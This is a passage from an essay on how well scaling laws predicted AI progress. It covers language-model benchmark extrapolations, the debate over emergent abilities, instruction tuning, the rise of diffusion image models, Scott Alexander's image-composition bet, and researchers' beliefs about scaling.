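The most careful early attempt to supply the missing step came in December 2020, from Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. Finnveden used the scores from the GPT-3 paper but did not plot them against model size. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, far more than OpenAI's recipe called for in the small ones, so the small models were unusually good for their size and a plot against size would understate the benefit of growth. The projection went like this:

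1. Sort the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescale each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the best possible result as 1.
2. Plot each category against the logarithm of the model's loss.
3. Fit a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the points, since scores must flatten out as they near the top.
4. Use the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to find how much compute each lower loss would require.

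Predicting what a model can do from its loss depends on the assumption that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on tests, however they reached that loss. Finnveden thought this was reasonable on average, with deviations on individual tests.

Scores in most categories rose at similar rates, in nearly straight lines, and GPT-3 stayed on the trend set by the smaller models. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and a set of logic questions that people had written to fool language models. Finnveden explained the first two as narrow tasks with a trick to them, so a model that begins to learn the trick soon gets nearly everything right. A broad average hides such cases if no single category counts for too much. The average in the GPT-3 paper accelerates at the end partly because 10 of its tests are arithmetic. When Finnveden gave each category equal weight,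 most of the acceleration went away.

The projection implied that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, at a cost of about $1 billion. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that five or six orders of magnitude would be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, but better software might reduce the cost to $10–100 billion, and five to ten years of cheaper hardware might reduce it to $1–10 billion. Finnveden wrote that models that good should be more than able to automate many tasks in customer service, personal assistance and routine research, but probably not most of the economy. Finnveden published this estimate of the cost of useful language automation two years before ChatGPT, and a large technology company could have afforded it.

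Finnveden made the first check in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) by adding PaLM, Google's new model, to the old chart. PaLM's average score was right on the trend. Compared with the trend for each task, its scores were on trend for commonsense reasoning and reading, above it for SuperGLUE, a standard suite of language tests, and below it for trivia, sentence completion and pronoun puzzles.

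That is a decent result but a weak test. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden had to infer it from the model's size and data. He used OpenAI's formula, while DeepMind was showing that OpenAI's recipe for balancing size and data was wrong. Two years of better methods should also have put PaLM above a trend based on 2020 methods, so merely matching the trend could count as a slight disappointment. And PaLM used only about eight times GPT-3's compute, while the important part of the projection was for models using a thousand to a million times as much. A year later, GPT-4 was also close to the trend on the four of these tests for which OpenAI published scores. By then the models were running out of room to improve on many of the 2020 tests, which makes those tests less useful for judging later models.

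### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Several of the people who had worked on OpenAI's scaling laws moved to a new company, Anthropic, and described the problem there. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that a large model's loss is highly predictable but its specific abilities are not. They compare the loss to a season's average temperature, which is easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day. Any one task is like a single day, because it is a tiny part of what a model can write.

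They give two examples besides GPT-3's addition. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The full model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very slowly over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of a set of problems to 13% when their size doubled from 68 billion parameters to 138 billion.

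Some of this suddenness comes from the choice of model sizes. DeepMind trained no models between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained none between 13 billion and 175 billion. A steady rise can look like a leap when the sizes tested are so far apart. The rise would still have surprised forecasters, who always have to predict from the smaller models alone.

Ganguli and colleagues add that people have to think of a task before they can measure how well a model does it, a problem no curve can solve. A game called *AI Dungeon* used GPT-3 to tell fantasy stories, and players found that with the right prompts they could get it to discuss anything. The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's own language models could predict from a short description whether a defendant would reoffend, though nobody should use such models for this. As the models grew, both their accuracy and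 their tendency to wrongly predict that Black defendants would reoffend approached those of COMPAS, software that produces such risk scores for US courts. Nobody had set out to build this ability, and nobody would have noticed it without a test.

Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. They collected dozens of examples from several families of models, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM.

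Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer, a model has the same chance of getting each digit right, and it gets credit only if all four are right. If the chance per digit rises from 30% to 55% to 95%, the score rises from 0.8% to 9% to 81%. The score increases a hundredfold even though the chance per digit only roughly triples. I made up the chances per digit, but the resulting scores are close to GPT-3's last three scores on three-digit addition.

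When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the scores of models in the GPT-3 family improved steadily with size. With many more test questions, they could also measure small differences among weak models that had all seemed to score zero. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by scoring them harshly.

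OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) had found evidence for this view. It measured the probability that GPT-3 models gave to the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, rather than whether they wrote that answer. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew. Wei and colleagues had also seen the loss improve on some tasks where accuracy was still flat, and had warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress.

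So the claim that abilities appear suddenly, without gradual improvement beforehand, is mostly wrong. They are still hard to forecast, for two reasons. First, all-or-nothing scoring often matches what users need, and on that scale the change really is abrupt. Someone who asks for a sum needs every digit, and a bookkeeping program that gets each digit right 55% of the time is useless. Second, a smooth measure helps forecasters only if they know which one to use, collect it from small models, and know how it translates into useful answers. In 2020 no one had published all of that for the abilities that turned out to matter.

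A smooth loss curve can also hide changes in what a model does. Henighan and colleagues asked models of increasing size to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave almost no probability to either correct answer. Larger ones treated the question as one about presidents but favoured George Washington for both. Only the largest got both right. The loss on the correct answers fell steadily across these three quite different kinds of behaviour.

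### Forecasting scores before training ends

If researchers can find a smooth measure and collect it from small models, they can sometimes predict a score in advance. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. As well as its loss forecast, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a forecast of how well the model would write short programs, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so OpenAI measured each model's pass rate, the share of its attempts at a problem that succeeded, and averaged the logarithms:

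$$-\mathbb{E}[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Here $C$ is compute, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the small models. The formula has the same form as a scaling law for loss, because taking the logarithm turns an abrupt rise in passes into a gradual one.

OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the group shown in the report, which has 23 problems, and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Leaving out the hardest problems matters because a new ability would show up in exactly the problems that small models never solve. On those problems, the small models' pass rate is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the method has nothing to extend. OpenAI also acknowledged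 that some abilities remain hard to predict. On one test of whether a model judges a past bet by the odds rather than by its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Other developers have had similar success on chosen tests. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers used compute to predict the probability a model would give to the correct answers on a science exam, then used that probability to predict its score. The method extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the score of their largest model. Scores averaged over many tasks are also fairly predictable. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, covers models of 36 sizes across five orders of magnitude of compute and finds that overall scores on BIG-bench and MMLU follow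 a fairly smooth S-curve.

Performance on single tasks is still often hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance scaled predictably only 39% of the time. Selective examples can make task forecasting look much better or much worse than that.

Some forecasters no longer start from the loss. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, starts from a model's release date in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). It predicts the model's Chatbot Arena rating from that date, then predicts scores on software, security and AI research tasks from the rating. Chatbot Arena ratings come from people comparing two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The paper makes separate forecasts for models with basic tools and prompts and for models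 with well-optimised ones, because the same model can score very differently with each.

Extrapolating these trends assumes that progress will continue at its old pace, but it sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with two changes that the loss curve does not measure: the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

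Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, on raw text. That loss does not reflect the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. This mattered for policy in late 2026, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's loss trend in November and proposed that laboratories use loss, along with other measurements, to limit how far they advance before their safety work catches up.

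### Tuning

The second stage of training already mattered in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to do what users asked. A plain language model continues a text, so it may respond to a question with similar questions. The researchers paid contractors to write good responses to a range of prompts and trained the models to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several of the models' responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate network to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that this network scored highly.

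OpenAI called the tuned models InstructGPT. People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. By the size law of Kaplan and colleagues, a 1.3-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 2.3 nats before tuning, while GPT-3's was 1.73. A lower loss means better text prediction, so anyone who used loss to guess which model people would prefer would have chosen GPT-3.

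The contractors were judging how well a response served the request, so their preference does not mean that the small model knew more or reasoned better. Much of GPT-3's ability was hard to reach with an ordinary question, and in that respect the result supports nostalgebraist's complaint that prompts were a poor measure of what a model could do. Size still helped among tuned models, and people preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to the untuned one of the same size about 85% of the time. The final stage of tuning for that model took about 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the compute that went into GPT-3, so a forecaster who counted only compute would have seen almost no change.

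OpenAI trained ChatGPT for conversation with nearly the same method it had used for InstructGPT. InstructGPT had been the default for OpenAI's paying developers since January 2022, so for them much of what was new in ChatGPT that November was the conversational format. Users could follow up, object or ask for a correction without writing a new prompt, and they could do it on a free web page. Scaling laws do not account for product decisions like these.

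### Better methods

The 2020 curves also hold the training method fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by the compute it saves. A new technique that lets developers reach the same ability with half the compute doubles their efficiency and shifts the whole curve of ability against compute to the left. Developers can then use less compute to train an equally able model, or the same amount to train a better one.

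Estimates of the pace differ widely. The standard figure, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given level in the first stage of training fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly reduction for 2023 to 2025. That figure includes tuning and other later training, and it measures how efficiently developers can match existing abilities, which is easier than reaching new ones. A single yearly rate can also mislead because some improvements, such as DeepMind's correction to the split between parameters and text, save more compute at large scale than at small.

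Kaplan writes that most of the recent growth in what models can do has come from better algorithms rather than more compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates have usually been too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better methods.

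That describes recent years, and the balance between 2020 and 2022 may have been different. But even at the slower estimate of threefold a year, better methods in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT would have had the same effect as about 16 times as much compute, which under the 2020 compute law would lower the loss by 13%. Someone who extended that law using only an accurate guess at future budgets would have expected too little improvement. Finnveden did allow for better methods, guessing that they might make training 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years. Gains of threefold a year would make it about 240 times more efficient over the same period.

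## Was the jump in image generation projected?

Published scaling curves projected that image generation would improve, but not how fast or why. In October 2020, OpenAI showed that larger models predict images better, and the first DALL-E, which it announced three months later, was the kind of system its curves described. But the change people noticed in 2022, from cartoonish drawings to pictures that could pass for photographs, came more from a new method than from larger models. The curves did not cover that method, and hardly anyone expected it to become standard.

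### Pixels as tokens

A Transformer can predict both images and text if each image is first turned into a sequence. For *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, OpenAI's researchers shrank about 100 million web images to tiny squares and listed their pixels row by row. Each pixel became three tokens, one each for its red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 255. An 8×8 image therefore became 192 tokens, and a 32×32 image became 3,072. The model predicts each value from the ones before it, so the loss means the same thing as it does for text. The researchers also trained models on short videos and on images with captions.

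In each case the loss fit a power law plus a constant:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the compute or the number of parameters, and $x_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the kind of data. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness in the images that no model can predict, such as the exact grain of a photograph. The second term is the reducible loss, which a better model could still remove. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the irreducible loss for language, even from GPT-3's results, but their models nearly reached the irreducible loss for very small images.

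| Image size | Irreducible loss (nats per image) | Reducible loss left at 1 billion parameters | Parameters needed to cut that to 4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 602 | 4 | about 1 billion |
| 16×16 | 2,026 | 28 | about 7 trillion |
| 32×32 | 6,806 | about 360 | about 10²⁴ |

(The last two columns come from putting numbers into the published fits. The bottom right figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since a small change in the exponent moves it a long way.)

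An 8×8 image has only 64 pixels, so a nearly perfect model of such images has no practical use. But it showed that the power law held almost down to the floor, which gave the team some confidence in extending the curves for larger images. The extended curves were discouraging. Getting within 1 nat of the floor takes about 1,900 petaflop/s-days at 8×8, roughly half of what GPT-3 used, but 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop/s-days at 32×32, which is still smaller than most thumbnails.

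Henighan and colleagues pointed out that practical tasks don't require a perfect model of images. But the curves don't show how imperfect a model can be before people stop liking its pictures. The team's evidence on that point was informal. They gave models of different sizes the top half of a 32×32 image to complete, and the larger models' completions looked more like photographs.

A more careful experiment supported Gwern's argument that the last small reductions in loss are the valuable ones. Researchers retrained their image-generation models to label photographs. The labelling error kept falling along a straight line as the models grew, even at sizes where the generation loss had almost stopped improving.

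### How much a caption helps

For text-to-image models, the researchers placed a caption of up to 128 tokens before a 32×32 image and compared the loss on the image with its real caption and with a blank one. The difference measures how much information about the image the model gets from the caption. Models with about a billion parameters got about 8 nats from an average caption, or roughly 10% of the information in the text.

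That share grew only with the logarithm of model size, so doubling it to 20% would take about 3 trillion parameters, 17 times as many as GPT-3 had. The researchers thought other designs might do better, but guessed that those designs would improve with size in a similar way.

Someone who read all this in late 2020 could have inferred that text-to-image models would improve steadily as they grew, and would slowly get better at following captions, but not when their pictures would start to look real. They could also have guessed that OpenAI would build a large one, since the paper credits Aditya Ramesh, later the first author of the DALL-E paper, with advice on the caption experiments.

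### DALL-E

Most earlier researchers in text-to-image generation had looked for better model designs to train on a fixed, fairly small set of images. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) asked whether the size of the models and datasets was limiting progress. Their early experiments used at most 1.2 billion parameters and 3.3 million captioned images. They then trained DALL-E, which had 12 billion parameters, on 250 million captioned images from the internet.

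DALL-E works like a language model with a second vocabulary:

1. One network learns to compress a 256×256 image into a 32×32 grid of tokens, each from a vocabulary of 8,192. The grid has 192 times fewer tokens than the image has colour values.
2. A Transformer learns to predict the caption and then the 1,024 image tokens, one after another.
3. To draw a picture, the Transformer continues the user's caption with image tokens, and the first network turns those back into pixels.
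4. A separate OpenAI model called CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a caption, picks the best of up to 512 attempts.

Pixel loss is a poor guide to how good a picture looks, for the same reason that images are compressed first. Ramesh and colleagues note that a model trained on raw pixels uses much of its capacity on fine detail rather than on the larger structure that makes objects recognisable. Compression removes much of that detail but leaves some blur in things like a cat's fur or the writing on a shopfront.

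Five judges voted DALL-E's picture more realistic than the best earlier system's 90% of the time, and a better match for the caption 93% of the time. DALL-E did much worse than earlier systems on a specialised set of bird photographs. It could also do some things its developers had not anticipated. For example, when given a photograph of a cat as the top half of an image and a caption asking for the same cat as a sketch below, it could sometimes draw the sketch.

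This fits the scaling story well, because OpenAI took a simple method that worked for text, made the model and the dataset much larger, and got a better and more general system. Ramesh and colleagues drew the same conclusion. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) places DALL-E in a line of similar work that includes CogView, a model from about the same time with 4 billion parameters, trained on 30 million captioned images.

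### Starting from noise

Diffusion models generate pictures in a very different way. In December 2021, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, described one that OpenAI had trained on DALL-E's dataset. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take an image and its caption from the dataset.
2. Add random noise to the image. The amount varies from a faint speckle to so much that nothing of the image remains.
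3. Give the network the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and have it estimate the noise.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the noise that went in.

To generate an image, a diffusion model starts with pure noise and the user's caption. At each step, it estimates the noise and removes a little of it, until a clean image is left. For most of its published samples, GLIDE took 150 steps to produce a 64×64 image, and a second diffusion model enlarged it to 256×256 in 27 more. Unlike an autoregressive model, which can't change a token after generating it, a diffusion model can revise the whole image at every step.

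On its own this gives mediocre results. GLIDE's pictures improved greatly with classifier-free guidance, a technique that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans had introduced the same year. During part of training, the developers replace a fifth of the captions with blanks, so the network learns to remove noise both with and without a caption. When drawing, it makes both estimates at every step, and the program exaggerates the difference:

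$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\text{blank}) + s\,[\epsilon(\text{caption}) - \epsilon(\text{blank})]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the estimated noise and $s$ is the guidance scale. Suppose the network estimates 0.2 for one pixel with a blank caption and 0.3 with the real one. At a scale of 1, the program uses 0.3, as in ordinary diffusion. At a scale of 3, which GLIDE used for the images people judged, it uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the caption shifts the estimate three times as far.

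Guided images look better and match their captions more closely, but they are less varied. In a sense they are also less accurate, because guidance moves them away from the range of images the model has learned. People prefer them anyway. Because guidance is applied while the program generates an image, it can transform the results without changing the model's loss, so no loss curve could have projected its effect.

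### The smaller model wins

GLIDE had 3.5 billion parameters, plus 1.5 billion in the model that enlarged its images, while DALL-E had 12 billion. GLIDE trained on the same images as DALL-E, with about the same compute. Nichol and colleagues asked people to compare the two models' pictures under conditions that increasingly favoured DALL-E.

| Conditions | GLIDE preferred for realism | GLIDE preferred for matching the caption |
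|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 84% | 80% |
| CLIP picks DALL-E's best attempt | 87% | 69% |
| The same, and GLIDE's images go through DALL-E's compression | 66% | 61% |

The last row shows that much of DALL-E's disadvantage in realism came from its blurry compression rather than from its Transformer. GLIDE still won.

The middle row is very close to the 89% and 72% that OpenAI reported four months later for DALL-E 2, which is also a diffusion model. The two tests may have differed in their prompts and judges, but most of the improvement that amazed people in April 2022 seems to have already existed in December 2021, in a model that took no more compute to train than DALL-E.

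Nichol and colleagues also trained a version of GLIDE with 300 million parameters, which makes it possible to compare the effects of size and guidance directly. They turned people's preferences into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings for realism were:

| Parameters | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
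| 300 million | −132 | 28 |
| 3.5 billion | −24 | 133 |

Making the model nearly 12 times larger added about 105 points, and guidance added about 160. The small model with guidance beat the large one without it. Guidance improved caption matching even more, adding 207 points to the small model's score and 168 to the large one's. Size still mattered, since the small model more often gave a colour or clothing to the wrong object.

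### Imagen and Parti

Google's Imagen, from May 2022, is a diffusion model that uses a language model called T5-XXL to turn the caption into numbers for its image networks. T5-XXL had been trained on text alone, and Google's researchers left it unchanged. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, they report that enlarging either the text encoder or the network that generates the image improved results, but enlarging the text encoder helped much more. The 2020 scaling curves would not have led anyone to look there.

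Imagen's largest text encoder had 4.6 billion parameters, more than twice as many as its main image network. Judges preferred pictures made with it to those made with CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from captioned images, in all 11 categories of a test of difficult prompts. When people chose between an Imagen picture and a real photograph with the same caption, they thought Imagen's looked more real about 39% of the time, or 44% when the pictures had no people in them.

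A month later, Google researchers showed that the older approach, which generates an image one token at a time as DALL-E does, could do just as well. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented Parti, which generates 1,024 tokens per image, in four sizes: 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. Image quality and the match with the caption improved consistently with size, and the largest model was the best at complicated scenes and at prompts that needed knowledge of the world.

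The usual automatic score for these systems is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. A lower score means a closer match.

| System | Method | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (January 2021) | Autoregressive | 12 billion | 18 to 28 |
| GLIDE (December 2021) | Diffusion | 5 billion | 12.2 |
| Imagen (May 2022) | Diffusion | 7.6 billion | 7.3 |
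| Parti (June 2022) | Autoregressive | 20 billion | 7.2 |

The parameter counts for GLIDE and Imagen include the text encoders and the networks that enlarge the images. DALL-E's FID score is a range because the GLIDE paper reports about 28 and the Imagen paper reports 17.9. DALL-E 2 scored 10.4. FID only partly agrees with human judgement, so the tiny gap between Imagen and Parti doesn't show that either model is better.

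### How much of it was scale?

Parti is the best evidence for the 2020 curves. It is an autoregressive Transformer that kept improving as it grew, and it matched the best diffusion model of its day, so diffusion was probably not the only way to reach that quality. But Parti had only 1.7 times as many parameters as DALL-E. It also had a better image tokenizer, a pretrained text encoder, and classifier-free guidance, which Yu and colleagues adopted from diffusion models. The extra parameters probably do not account for most of the difference between the two models.

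Scale mattered more for reaching DALL-E than for the step from DALL-E to GLIDE. None of these systems would have worked with the few million captioned images that researchers commonly used before DALL-E. But OpenAI already had a large dataset and a large training budget for DALL-E, and GLIDE needed no more of either.

Baidu found in 2017 that a better design shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope. The GLIDE ratings for realism seem to follow a similar pattern, because increasing the model's size raised its rating by about as many points with guidance as without it. Henighan and colleagues may therefore have been right that other designs would improve with size in a similar way. Language developers mostly kept the same kind of network between 2020 and 2022, so a forecaster could extend one curve. In image generation, changing the design improved results more than scaling up any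 one design did.

Stable Diffusion, the image generator that spread most widely at first, was also one of the smaller ones. It reduces computation by removing noise from a compressed version of the picture and expanding the result at the end. It was small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card, whereas DALL-E's parameters alone take up about 24 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who assumed that good image generation would need ever larger models would have expected it to stay in the data centres of a few companies.

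Even committed believers in scaling did not foresee the rise of diffusion models. Gwern wrote in 2022 that no one had expected them to "come out of nowhere in June 2020" and become the dominant design, and had not seen anyone try to explain afterwards why people should have expected it. Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published an influential diffusion model that June, four months before OpenAI published its scaling curves for images. Gwern's admission carries some weight because an advocate of scaling has good reason to credit scale.

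Researchers have since begun to apply scaling analysis to diffusion models. Gwern's *'AI scaling' directory* lists a 2026 paper on the compute-optimal scaling of diffusion models that generate text.

### Scott Alexander's bet

DALL-E 2 could make beautiful pictures but often mixed up which object had which property. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked it for a stained glass window showing a woman and a raven in a library, one result showed a figure that was half human and half raven. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems within a few months of further research. A reader, Vitor, replied that the problems were central, because solving them would require a real internal model of the world.

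In June 2022 they bet $100 on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would get prompts for five pictures:

- a stained glass picture of a woman in a library, where a raven on her shoulder holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital art picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
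- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would have ten tries at each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He counted three successful prompts for Imagen, two for Parti, and none for DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion. Imagen would not generate people, so the prompts asked for robots instead. Readers objected that Imagen had not got the scenes quite right, so Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had professional labellers check the pictures. They accepted only the picture of the cat. They thought the llama's bell looked more like a globe, the robot was hardly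 a farmer, and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

| Date | Model | Prompts right | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander |

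The number of pictures counted as correct depended a good deal on who was judging. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four for Imagen 3. The final result was much clearer, because ChatGPT 4o got every picture right on the first try. Gwern accepted that the ball was red and agreed that Alexander had won the bet.

The bet's terms were generous to Alexander. A model with a 10% chance of getting a scene right on each try has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Alexander would win the bet about three times out of four with such a model, even though it hadn't mastered the scenes. That might have cast doubt on a narrow win in 2023 or 2024, but it makes no difference for a model that needed only one try per scene.

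Alexander was right that the problem would be solved without a conceptual revolution, but it took at least two and a half years, not the few months he expected. Forecasters on Metaculus were also too optimistic. Its question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) drew 85 forecasts, and the community put the chance that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023 at 90%, but none did.

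The bet is also weaker evidence for scale than it may seem, because its terms allowed any model that existed in 2025, however its developers had built it. Surge AI nonetheless presented it as a test of whether bigger but not fundamentally different models would fix the errors. Alexander had credited Imagen's early results to "simple scaling and normal progress," and "normal progress" covers everything from guidance to better captions. Imagen does support the original guess about language models, because enlarging the language model that encoded its prompts helped pictures match those prompts more than enlarging the image network did.

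In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specific terms but denied that this settled the problem of combining parts correctly into a whole. Alexander had found a prompt that ChatGPT 4o still got wrong. It asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. Ten months later, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT 4o's successor, ChatGPT Images 2.0, of a police car chasing a pelican on a bicycle, with an astronaut riding the pelican and a horse riding the astronaut.

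## Did researchers believe that scaling would keep working?

Even in the summer of 2022, only 17% of language researchers in a survey agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. The respondents had guessed that 47% would agree.

Researchers who doubted scaling had different objections. Some expected the loss curves to flatten. Some accepted the curves but denied that a lower loss would bring understanding. Others thought that building ever larger models was a bad idea even if it worked. People often treated these objections as one, but evidence that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

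### The bitter lesson

In March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, posted *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay that became the best-known statement of faith in computing power. Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, and they enjoy it, but then progress stalls and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes them.

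Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained hand-built knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that researchers plan as if the supply of computation were fixed because it keeps getting cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. He thought the field had still not learned the lesson.

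Sutton's essay has no curve and does not mention language models, so it made no prediction about them. He did not expect them to work as well as they did. "Language seemed different," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He was also unsure whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson, since they use enormous amounts of computation but get their knowledge from people. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They got much better by taking in the internet, but the internet is finite, and he thinks relying on human knowledge will eventually hold them back.

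The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the networks behind the great successes in image labelling had human knowledge built into them, because engineers had designed them around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. In his view, human ingenuity had only moved from writing rules to designing networks and assembling training data. He also thought that most universities already couldn't afford the training, and that the slowing of Moore's law would make this problem worse.

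Brooks had just attended a two-day workshop on deep learning at the National Academy of Sciences, where he found that designing structure for a task was "much more in vogue" than Sutton's approach. This is one person's impression of one meeting, but Sutton, who argued the other side, also thought that most of the field disagreed with him.

### Gwern's surprise

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* is specifically about language models. Gwern had been highly sceptical of the hypothesis since 2004 and came round slowly during the 2010s. Before GPT-3, Gwern concluded from the large models of the previous year or so, such as Google's T5 and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, that the scaling curves had started to bend. Gwern expected that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

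GPT-3 went well past that size and the gains continued. Gwern had read the scaling papers beforehand but gave more weight to his general impression of recent models than to the published fits. So one of the most committed believers in scaling did not fully believe the projection until OpenAI had tested it.

In the 2020 essay, Gwern also thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Gwern harshly criticised the experts who had spent the 2010s warning of hype, writing that they spoke in a tone of calm authority, gave no numbers that events could prove wrong, and rarely admitted a mistake afterwards. The complaint about numbers is fair, but it applied to both sides. By December 2020, Gwern had found almost no researcher willing to say which abilities a model with a trillion parameters would have.

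### The reception of GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without a blog post or a press campaign, and Gwern recalls little public discussion beyond some snide dismissals. Two years later, Gwern described the initial consensus with the title of a blog post from when the paper came out, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper".

nostalgebraist (2020) wrote that post within days of the paper's release. The author was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and thought Transformers extremely interesting, which made this paper all the more annoying. GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". The earlier model had shown people what much larger Transformers could do, but by 2020 everyone knew.

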